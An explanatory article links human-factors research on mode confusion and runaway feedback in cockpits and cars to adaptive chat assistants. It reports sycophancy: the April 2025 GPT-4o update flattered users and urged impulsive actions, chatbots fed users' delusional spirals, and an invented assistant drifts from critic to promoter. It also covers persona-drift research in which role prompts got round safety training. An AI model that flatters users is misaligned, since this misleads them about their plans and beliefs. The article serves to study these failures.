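# Mode Confusion and Runaway Feedback Between Users and Adaptive AI Assistants

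## What are mode confusion and runaway feedback, and how are they connected?

Mode confusion occurs when a user believes a machine is in one mode but it is in another. For example, a driver may think the cruise control is off when it is on. Runaway feedback is a loop in which each side's response makes the other side's next response stronger. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered both problems in aircraft decades ago. Both can now arise in conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT.

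An adaptive assistant is an AI system that converses with a person and changes its behaviour in response to that person's messages, history or inferred state. It may explain tax to a beginner in plain words and to an accountant in the language of the statute, or drop its usual chattiness and offer a helpline number when a message suggests that someone is in danger. People usually want this, but it can cause problems when they don't notice that the behaviour has changed, or when their reactions to the change push it further.

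### Modes

A mode is a state in which a system responds to the same input in a characteristically different way than it would in another state. For example, the "a" key produces a lowercase or capital letter depending on whether the typist turned on Caps Lock earlier. Accidentally typing a password in capitals is a mode error, an action that would have been right in the mode the user had in mind. Mode confusion is the user's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and it can last a long time before it leads to an error.

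*Modes*, a set of DePaul University course notes, quotes the interface designer Jef Raskin's definition of a modal interface. He calls an interface modal with respect to a gesture only if its response depends on the current state and the user's attention is not on that state. Caps Lock therefore causes no problem for a typist who is looking at its light.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that works both the television and the video recorder. A viewer starts a film, the phone rings, and the viewer presses mute. Nothing happens, because the remote is still sending commands to the recorder. No light or display shows which machine the remote is controlling, so the viewer has to remember which button they pressed last.

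In Andre and Degani's second example, Degani was driving on a wet night and set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the setting. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for the junction. Just below 40 the cruise control re-engaged, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty. This was an indirect mode change because he had given no command at that moment. The switches looked the same whether the system was only on or was holding a stored speed. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted the acceleration without remembering what he had pressed.

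Degani lacked mode awareness, which means knowing the current mode, what the system will do in it and what would change it. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to similar failures, from misidentifying the mode to being unable to predict what comes next. Mode awareness is harder to measure than to define, and Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, open a discussion of how sound the existing tests are for drivers of partly automated cars.

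### A critic becomes a co-author

Some settings in chat assistants are modes, like Caps Lock. For example, two assistants built on the same model can differ in whether they can search the web, depending on how someone configured them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who asked the model itself what the assistant could do, and others who insisted that it had an ability just after it replied that it didn't.

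Other changes happen without a switch. In an invented example, a woman with a steady job is thinking of starting a business that repairs commuters' bicycles at their workplaces for a monthly fee, and she asks an assistant to find the weak points. It points out that few people cycle in winter, that a van and a mechanic cost the same all year round, and that many offices are a short walk from a repair shop. She answers these objections, some of them well. She then asks for help wording the offer, then for a name, then for a page to show an investor.

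By the thirtieth message, the assistant is writing about "our customers". When the founder asks whether £40 a month is too much, it explains that the price signals quality. At the third message, it would have told her that a walk-in repair costs less. Finally she asks whether the idea is any good, and the assistant says it is one of the stronger small-business ideas around. This answer is closer to promotional copy, but the founder takes it for the verdict of a critic she has won over.

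Some of the change in tone may be deserved, since a fair critic also warms to a plan when its author has met the objections. But nothing she wrote was relevant to what a walk-in repair costs. The answer about the £40 changed because the assistant was now doing a different job, and nothing on the screen showed that it had switched.

Real users report misreadings like hers. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user recalls being "deeply convinced that my project would be successful" because of ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or validate a user at the expense of accuracy. In the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a chatbot assures a user that their remark was the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Neither quotation shows whether the assistant began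 as a critic, so they support the second half of the founder's story better than the first.

### Feedback loops and loop gain

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as the connection of two or more changing systems so that each influences the other. This differs from the everyday sense of comments on somebody's work. In a feedback loop, each system's output becomes the other's next input. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it warms up, so the loop counteracts changes in temperature.

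A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker can turn a cough into a howl. The microphone picks up the cough, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker sends it back to the microphone, where the cycle repeats. Loop gain is the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. With a gain of 0.8, ten trips shrink a disturbance to about a tenth of its original size, while with a gain of 1.2 they make it about six times as large. Feedback runs away when the gain stays above one long enough for a small disturbance to become large.

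The howl grows until the amplifier reaches its limit, and by then the cough that started it no longer matters. So sound engineers turn the amplifier down or move the microphone rather than trying to prevent coughs.

### Three loops of different speeds

A chat assistant and its user form a loop because the assistant's replies become part of its later input. The assistant uses a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. The developer guide from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". To hold a conversation, the surrounding software resends the earlier messages, from both the user and the model, with each new one.

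So at message thirty, the model receives everything the founder has written and all its own replies. When she writes an enthusiastic message, the model replies more warmly, which makes her next message more enthusiastic, and both stay in the transcript. Each cycle of this loop lasts as long as it takes her to read a reply and type an answer.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of how false beliefs grow in such exchanges, separates four paths of influence. The chatbot affects the person, the person affects the chatbot, and each side's messages affect its own later ones. The chatbot's effect on itself is easy to overlook. An investor page that the chatbot wrote at message twenty is part of its input at message thirty, whether or not the founder mentions it again.

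*Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports an early test of whether this loop can form. Programs playing people with different degrees of paranoia talked with the small model GPT-4o-mini for ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 simulations, the simulated user's paranoia increased the chatbot's, and the chatbot's increased the user's. Because both sides were programs, the result is evidence about the mechanism but provides little evidence about how people behave.

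The second loop runs across one user's conversations and depends on memory. Some assistants keep notes about a user or carry an earlier conversation forward. If the founder's notes say that she is building a bicycle-repair company, the assistant may start her next conversation as co-author and may never act as critic for her again. Each pass through this loop takes hours or weeks, depending on how often she comes back. There is little evidence for this loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

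The slowest loop passes through all users. People rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer uses the ratings in training, and the retrained model goes out to everyone, who then rate its replies. The ratings are therefore feedback in the engineer's sense as well as the everyday one. Each cycle takes weeks or months. OpenAI, for example, counted five major updates to its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year.

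One of those updates, in April 2025, shows how user ratings can affect a model's behaviour. In one stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the shift, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified it.

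The small group who tried the April update before its general release had seemed to like it, so the test that might have caught the problem relied on the same preference for agreeable answers that had helped to cause it. This preference is not rare. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* reports that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings towards sycophancy or related behaviour, while 1.3% reported a problem of trust. The April update was at most one cycle of the feedback loop. It gives good reason to think that users' reactions can make a model more agreeable, but it does not show whether repeated updates would compound the effect.

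The slower loops set the conditions for the fast one. Training that makes a model more agreeable raises the gain in every conversation, and when the model's memory is full of shared plans, the next conversation builds on them from the start.

### How a missed mode change raises the gain

The loop gain in the founder's case is how much warmer the assistant's reply becomes when her message is a little keener, multiplied by how much keener she becomes when the reply is a little warmer.

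Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is acting as a critic and responds to the user's enthusiasm by a factor of 0.5, while she responds to its praise by a factor of 0.8. The gain is the product of the two, 0.4, so a burst of excitement dies away in a few messages. Then the assistant becomes a co-author, and its factor rises to 1.5. If she noticed the change, she would discount its praise, as people discount praise from a friend who helped write the plan. With her factor down to 0.3, the gain would be 0.45 and the conversation would stay calm. But she hasn't noticed, so her factor stays at 0.8 and the gain rises to 1.2. Her confidence grows with each exchange, although she has learned nothing more about bicycles or offices.

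The two problems are connected because a mode change can raise the assistant's half of the gain, while mode confusion keeps the user's half from falling to compensate. The feedback loop can also cause the mode change that then strengthens it. The founder's enthusiasm helped turn the critic into a co-author, whereas Degani's mood played no part in switching his cruise control back on.

Each problem can also occur without the other. The viewer with the dead mute button is confused but nothing escalates, and an audience can hear a microphone howl while knowing exactly why. Being aware of the feedback doesn't always prevent it. In the mathematical model of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a user who suspects the chatbot of flattery, but is unsure how much it flatters, can still spiral into a false belief. The factor of 0.3 is therefore optimistic,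 because it assumes that the founder knows how far to discount.

Aviation offers a precedent for the link. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) treats pilot and aircraft as a single closed loop that sometimes produces violent oscillations. It attributes their onset to a trigger, which it defines as a mismatch between the pilot's control strategy and the aircraft's behaviour. A change of mode in the flight control system is one of the events it lists that can cause this mismatch. The pilot briefly keeps flying as if the mode had not changed.

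Researchers have only recently connected these two bodies of research for chat assistants, and the case for doing so rests partly on analogy. Earlier essays that applied lessons from automation to AI assistants dealt mainly with other problems. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* discusses lapses of vigilance, difficult takeovers, fading skills and excessive trust, while Gentile, in *Exploring user interaction challenges with large language models*, asks for interfaces that show what the system is doing and why. In the feedback research, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes sycophancy with an explicit feedback gain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, come closer to the human-factors tradition. They sorted 695 reported failures of AI systems and name mode error among the precedents for their work, but they caution that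 the older research concerned trained operators of machines with fixed functions.

The caution matters for the founder because her situation differs from a pilot's. A cockpit's designers define its modes, and a display shows which one is active. Nobody defined "co-author" as a mode of her assistant, and it may not have begun at any single message. Engineers can measure an aircraft's motion and calculate a gain from it, but enthusiasm has no agreed unit. She also hasn't been trained to watch for mode changes. But she can close the chat and ask a friend what £40 a month sounds like, while a pilot on final approach can't step away.

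## How do trained operators lose track of what an automated system is doing?

Airline pilots have training, a fixed list of modes and a display that names the active one, all of which the founder lacked, but they still lose track. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites an MIT study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's collection of reports. Confusion about climbing and descending accounted for 74% of the errors. These reports can't be used to calculate how often mode confusion happens, because pilots don't report mode changes they never noticed.

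### From word processors to autopilots

Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with simple devices such as word processors. A writer may think the program will insert new text when it is in overwrite mode, and lose a few words. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that errors of this kind do little damage because the user works at their own pace and the machine reacts only to what the user does. The mistake is therefore an action (an error of commission), and people usually check the result after pressing a key.

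An airliner's flight management system can follow a programmed route from take-off to landing while the pilots supervise. Its mode may change because a pilot pressed a button, because the aircraft reached a preset altitude, or because a pilot's settings would have made the aircraft fly unsafely. In the last two cases, the pilot has given no command at that moment and has little reason to look at the display. The typical mistake is then an error of omission, in which the pilot fails to step in when needed. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect for a long time, because the system can carry out a long series of steps on its own.

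The button an operator presses doesn't always determine the mode. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on designing safe systems, distinguishes four ways the mode can change. The operator may select a new mode directly. They may enter data, such as a target altitude, that changes the mode always or only in some circumstances. The aircraft's own state may trigger the change without any action by the operator. Or the operator may select one mode and get another.

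Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, used to say that pilots most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

### Twenty pilots on a simulated flight to San Francisco

To find out what pilots knew, Sarter and Woods first collected accounts of surprises from airline pilots and watched others learn to use a computerised cockpit. They then designed a 60-minute flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the situations that had caused trouble. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator with working instruments but no motion. An instructor in the other seat played the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures, and recorded the pilot's actions on a prepared sheet.

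The researchers called the built-in tests "probes". Before take-off, for example, the instructor set a thrust marker to a different value from the computer's and asked which value the automation would use. During a climb, the instructor pulled on the control column, which changed the mode. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the chosen altitude. The researchers asked other questions in the quiet parts of the flight.

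Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Many more had difficulty in unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking, but none of them mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. Below 64 knots on this aircraft, the autothrottle drives the throttles towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again.

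When the researchers asked about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised they had left it out. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Only four pilots had disconnected it at once, and one of those thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

Pilots also had trouble predicting the display. The two indications that matter most during the take-off run show that the autothrottle is setting take-off power and, later, that the pilot can move the throttles by hand. Five pilots expected both, 12 named only one and three could name neither. Five pilots knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing, becomes available.

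Late in the flight, the researchers cut off the simulated glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator and the steering bars vanished from a display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time this exactly. People are poor at noticing that something is missing. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a real case, in which the crew of a Turkish Airlines flight that crashed at Amsterdam in 2009 failed to notice that an important mode change had not happened.

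The alarming figure of 16 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often pilots would mishandle a real aborted take-off, because the scenario concentrated on known trouble spots and the pilots described this procedure instead of carrying it out. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could still have held the throttles back by hand without disconnecting the autothrottle. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would do so in a real take-off, because a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to move has no reason to hold them. The study is better evidence that qualified pilots can fly well on ordinary days despite serious gaps in their knowledge.

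### What experience changed

Fourteen of the pilots had flown the 737-300 on airline routes and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it and averaged more than 5,000 flying hours, all in older cockpits. The table shows how many pilots in each group had each problem.

| Problem | Experienced on the type (14) | Finishing training (6) |
|---|---|---|
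| Had difficulty using the navigation computer to join a given radio course | 7 | 6 |
| Could not say what happens after a command to climb too steeply | 5 | 6 |
| Could not describe how to program a descent to avoid traffic | 0 | 5 |
| Entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would reach it | 2 | 5 |
| Engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 5 | 3 |

Experience helped most with tasks that come up regularly. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three of their tasks (the first three in the table), and the aborted take-off was not one of them. One group had only six pilots, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

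In the fourth problem, pilots typed in a new altitude or course and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots were treating the computer like a colleague. A human co-pilot who hears a new altitude understands that they should fly to it, but this system also needed somebody to press a button.

The study's conclusion about how the two groups chose modes is less secure. There is decent evidence that experienced pilots fitted the mode to the situation, but not for Sarter and Woods's claim that the newer pilots tended to use the highest level of automation whatever the circumstances. The newer pilots' choices fit that claim on only one task out of three. Five of the six used the navigation computer to join the radio course, where nearly all the experienced pilots chose a quicker method. But all six used a simpler mode for a climb with a speed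 restriction, and five of six did so for an unplanned descent at high altitude. On the descent, the experienced pilots mostly programmed the computer, explaining that at 29,000 feet they had time.

Many pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. The researchers found more problems, and more severe ones, than earlier surveys of pilots had led them to expect. A pilot can fly normally for years using a few familiar methods, and situations that would expose a gap are rare. Pilots can't report gaps they don't know about, so mode awareness is hard to measure with a questionnaire.

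### Six design features that invite confusion

Leveson and colleagues identified six design features that make these mistakes more likely. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects.

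An ambiguous interface gives one input or display two meanings. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, in France. Depending on the mode, "33" on its control panel could mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees or a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. In the likely sequence given in *Engineering a Safer World*, the crew pressed a button to enter a new heading, which also switched the vertical mode from angle to rate, and then entered 33, meaning the angle. The accident report, quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), attributes the steep descent to an unintentional command by the crew, who believed the vertical mode "to be other than that which was actually selected". The official finding is therefore mode confusion, though the exact order of button presses is a reconstruction.

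An automated system behaves inconsistently when similar situations require different responses from the operator. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a flight system based on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, with many details invented. If the aircraft goes too fast during a descent, the system displays a request for more drag, and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. If it goes too slowly, the system displays a request for less drag, but the pilot can ignore it because the system adds engine power once the speed is 10 knots below target. A pilot who concludes from the slow case that the system looks after speed would be wrong in the fast case. Such software can be deterministic and still seem erratic to someone who can't see the conditions that determine its behaviour.

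The standard example of an indirect mode change is the crash of another A320 at Bangalore, India, in 1990. *Engineering a Safer World* describes the suspected sequence. The pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach. Normally this would not have changed the mode immediately, but the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier, so the autopilot had already begun to capture that altitude. Selecting a lower altitude in this state started a mode called open descent, which idles the engines and holds the chosen speed by pitching the nose down, regardless of altitude limits programmed earlier. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

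Missing feedback contributed to the same accident. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows how to steer along the planned path. The pilot flying had switched his off and assumed that his colleague would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have gone into a mode that controlled airspeed. But his colleague's stayed on, and each pilot could see only the status of his own, so neither had enough information to work out which mode would engage.

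Limits on authority stop operators from doing things the designers considered unsafe. On the 737-300, for example, if the pilot commands too steep a climb in the vertical speed mode, the system switches to another climb mode to keep a safe airspeed, and the pilot no longer gets the requested rate of climb. Eleven of the 20 pilots in the simulator study could not say that this would happen. This switch is also an indirect mode change, so the six features overlap. The limit is sensible most of the time, but *Engineering a Safer World* cautions that measures against operator error must not prevent a person from intervening in an emergency the designers misjudged.

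Sarter and Woods observed an unintended side effect in a later study of pilots in an A320 simulator. Pilots often program the approach as soon as air traffic control gives them a runway, because they will be busy later. If control then assigns a different runway and they enter the change, the system deletes all the altitude and speed limits they entered earlier, even those that still apply. The experienced pilots in the study did not know this.

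The list helps engineers find problems early, and they can search a design for some of the features automatically with a technique called model checking. But the list doesn't measure risk, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human-factors experts to judge whether a feature they find would confuse anyone. The list also comes from past accidents and studies, so it explains those cases well, but it's unclear how well it predicts new ones. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a general method of hazard analysis to the same problem.

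### Where pilots look

Showing the mode clearly does not fully solve the problem, because pilots often miss changes that are displayed. When an airliner's mode changes, the main flight display briefly draws a green box around the new mode. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing researchers found 30 to 40% of these changes go undetected. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots still strayed significantly from their intended path.

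In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated flight while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They checked basic flight information much more than the mode indications. They often failed to confirm modes they had selected themselves, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes a pilot looked at the mode indication but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

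That last finding limits what eye-tracking can prove. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, use the 2007 study to argue that looking at an indication doesn't guarantee awareness of it. A person can also be aware of something they haven't looked at directly. A recording of eye movements can show that a pilot never looked at the mode display, but not that a pilot who looked at it understood it.

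In older cockpits, pilots learned to scan the instruments in a fixed pattern. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, some A320 pilots report that they have stopped doing this and look instead at whatever they expect to change. This saves effort as long as their expectations are right, but they won't know to look for a mode change they don't expect.

In 2007, pilots reported two incidents in which an ordinary event triggered a mode change that they did not notice at first. In one, the first officer of a DC-9 was cleaning the controls with a wet wipe when he accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing. Light turbulence hid the slow climb until an altitude alert went off. In the other, the wake of a preceding aircraft shook a Boeing 737-700 during a turn, and the automation switched from the mode that steers to a chosen heading to a different mode. Neither pilot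 noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

In both cases something other than the mode display alerted the crew. Woods and Sarter (1998) report in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews often still have time to correct the problem, but the crew at Bangalore did not.

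Under what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, people have more to monitor, work out and tell each other as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent. Automation that is hard to follow adds to that work at the same time. A pilot with a growing problem therefore has less time and attention to keep track of the mode, which can make the problem worse.

### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain an error?

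The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to explaining errors like the Strasbourg crew's as a loss of mode awareness. If the only evidence that a crew lost awareness is that they made the error, the explanation just gives the error a new name. Because it sounds like a finding, investigators may also stop looking for the cause.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness and related concepts against this criticism. They argued that many experiments support the concepts, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance and use them to distinguish problems that need different remedies.

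The simulator study partly meets this standard. The researchers asked pilots which indications they expected to see, so their evidence about awareness did not depend on anyone making an error. A stronger test would check whether the pilots who predicted the indications correctly also handled the failures correctly.

On the aborted take-off, 16 pilots left out the autothrottle, for two different reasons. Thirteen did not understand how it controlled the throttles during take-off. The other three could describe it correctly in the debriefing but had not used this knowledge when it mattered, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. The 13 needed someone to explain the system, while the three needed practice in using what they knew under realistic conditions. Saying that all 16 "lost mode awareness" would be accurate, but it would not tell an instructor which kind of training each pilot needed.

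Sometimes operators lose track of an automated system because its interface doesn't show what it is doing. When Andre and Degani mapped the cruise control that had sent Degani's car into the intersection, they found five states, from fully manual to fully automatic. Only one change between states happened without the driver touching a control. That change surprised Degani, and the switches gave no sign of it. A light showing that the system was holding a speed would have warned him, which a course on mode awareness would not have done.

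Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies much less to Woods and Sarter's account, which holds that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, when the user's understanding of it has gaps, and when it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An investigator can check each of these conditions without knowing whether an accident followed, and a designer or trainer can change each of them. Woods and Sarter also reject the habit of blaming either the pilot or the automation alone, since the same gap in a pilot's knowledge may be harmless with one display and fatal with another. "Loss of mode awareness" is a fair description of what went wrong if someone also asks which of the conditions produced it.

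## In what sense does an AI assistant have modes, and what changes them?

An autopilot's manual lists its modes, but no manual lists all of an assistant's modes. Declared modes are the ones the developer built and could display, such as a different underlying model, a safety setting or memory switched on. Learned modes are lasting patterns of behaviour, such as role-play or habitual agreement, that a conversation brings out and that nobody programmed as settings. The founder's assistant was in a learned mode when it wrote about "our customers".

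### How ChatGPT began to switch models by itself

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a group of models with a router, which is software that decides which model will answer. The GPT-5 system card describes a fast model for most questions and a slower "reasoning" model for harder problems. The router chose between them according to the type of conversation, its complexity, any need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model answered the remaining messages.

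In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told users they didn't need to choose the "right" model because ChatGPT would adapt automatically. According to Fortune (2025), many users assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, and many critics blamed its poor reception on the router that chose which model answered. Two people could ask "GPT-5" the same question and, without knowing it, get answers from models of different strength.

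OpenAI also kept training the router on users' behavior, including when they switched models by hand and which responses they preferred. Unlike an autopilot's rules, which don't change in response to its pilots' habits, the conditions for a mode change could therefore shift just after a user had worked them out.

On 2 September 2025, the company said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon also switch some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

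By the end of the month, users of the older model GPT-4o were complaining about the replies they got. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that the switch was obvious only to people who asked, and that Turley's description covered far more than acute distress.

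TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn off the routing or easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that some people welcomed the safeguards, while others accused the company of treating adults like children. Only part of this anger concerns mode confusion, because a subscriber who wants GPT-4o for every topic would object to the switch even if a banner announced it.

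In October OpenAI changed the default model itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. ChatGPT could now become more careful without switching to another model, so a user who asked which model was active would not find out that its behaviour had changed.

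OpenAI has since cut back some of the switching. On 11 December 2025 it stopped automatically moving free users and Go plan subscribers to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Routing continued, however. In its coverage of an update to the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant, The Decoder said the model took over whenever the router classified a request as not needing reasoning or a user ran out of credits for heavier models. In release notes available in September 2026, OpenAI says that Plus and Pro subscribers no longer drop to a smaller voice model when they reach their limit. It also removed the separate "intelligence" levels for voice.

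### Memory, safety notes and age settings

While some of the switching between models went away, the default model began to adapt more to each person. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported in May that the new default, GPT-5.5 Instant, personalises its answers more, and that Plus and Pro subscribers on the web would get the enhanced version first. It added that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone or memory can trigger a backlash.

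In the same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a kind of memory meant for safety rather than convenience. A model writes short "safety summaries" when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. Someone who wrote about self-harm on Monday might therefore get a more guarded answer to a question about medicine doses on Wednesday.

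The summaries seem to work. In OpenAI's tests where risk emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. But the announcement doesn't mention telling users when a summary is in use. The summaries also scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistake could make ChatGPT cautious for a reason the user can't see or correct.

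Age settings are simpler. A parent can link their account to that of a teenager aged 13 or over, and rules for age-appropriate behaviour are then on by default, regardless of what the teenager writes. The setting works like Caps Lock, except that the parent turns it on instead of the teenager.

### When does a habit count as a mode?

"Co-author" is less obviously a mode. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) uses Leveson's definition of a mode as a mutually exclusive set of system behaviours. An autopilot fits this definition because it is either holding its altitude or climbing, but an assistant can be slightly warmer than before, or half in character. An assistant also has no switch for an engineer to find. The model is the same at message thirty as at message three, and only the transcript it receives is longer. On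 this view, the founder's assistant never changed mode but answered a different input.

But the founder doesn't experience the transcript as part of her question. She types one sentence about £40, and the earlier messages change the answer, just as a stored speed changed what Degani's car did when he lifted his foot. Modes can also shift gradually. Joshi and colleagues call a mode operationally relevant if the system responds differently to inputs while in it, so a gradual change matters to the founder once the answer goes from "too expensive" to "the price signals quality".

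The objection is right about behaviour that stops when its cause stops. If an assistant flatters people only in direct reply to gushing messages, calling this a "mode" adds nothing to the description. An operational test for a learned mode should therefore check both whether a probe message gets a different kind of answer than it would in a new conversation and whether that difference persists after its trigger has ended.

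To test the founder's assistant, a tester would copy the conversation at message thirty and ask the copy whether £40 a month is too much. They would ask the same question in a new chat containing the same facts about costs and customers, because those facts might justify a different answer. Then they would add several dull messages about registering for tax to another copy of the conversation and ask again. They would repeat each step many times, since a model's answers vary. The tester has to decide in advance how large the difference must be and how many dull messages it must persist through.

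### The assistant axis

Researchers knew before 2025 that models can slip out of an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out whether they can also slip out of their default character, the helpful assistant. Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, or are in its fellows programme.

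The researchers studied three models whose internals anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. The researchers recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, and averaged them separately for each role and for the model's ordinary replies.

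The roles differed most along a dimension with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The ordinary assistant was close to the consultants' end. The roles had similar positions in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the assistant axis.

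They also showed that the axis affects behaviour. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them much less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get round their safety training.

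To measure drift, the researchers had three other models play users and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three models tested moved far towards the other end, whichever model played the user. Models kept their usual character when asked for checklists or edits, but drifted when a user disclosed painful feelings, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

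The axis has no everyday unit, so the amount of drift is easier to understand through its effects. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Distance on the axis shows that a model has left its default character, but not which character it has taken on. Angels and demons, for example, were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

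One of their results counts against calling this drift a mode. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, a model should return to normal soon after the emotional messages stop.

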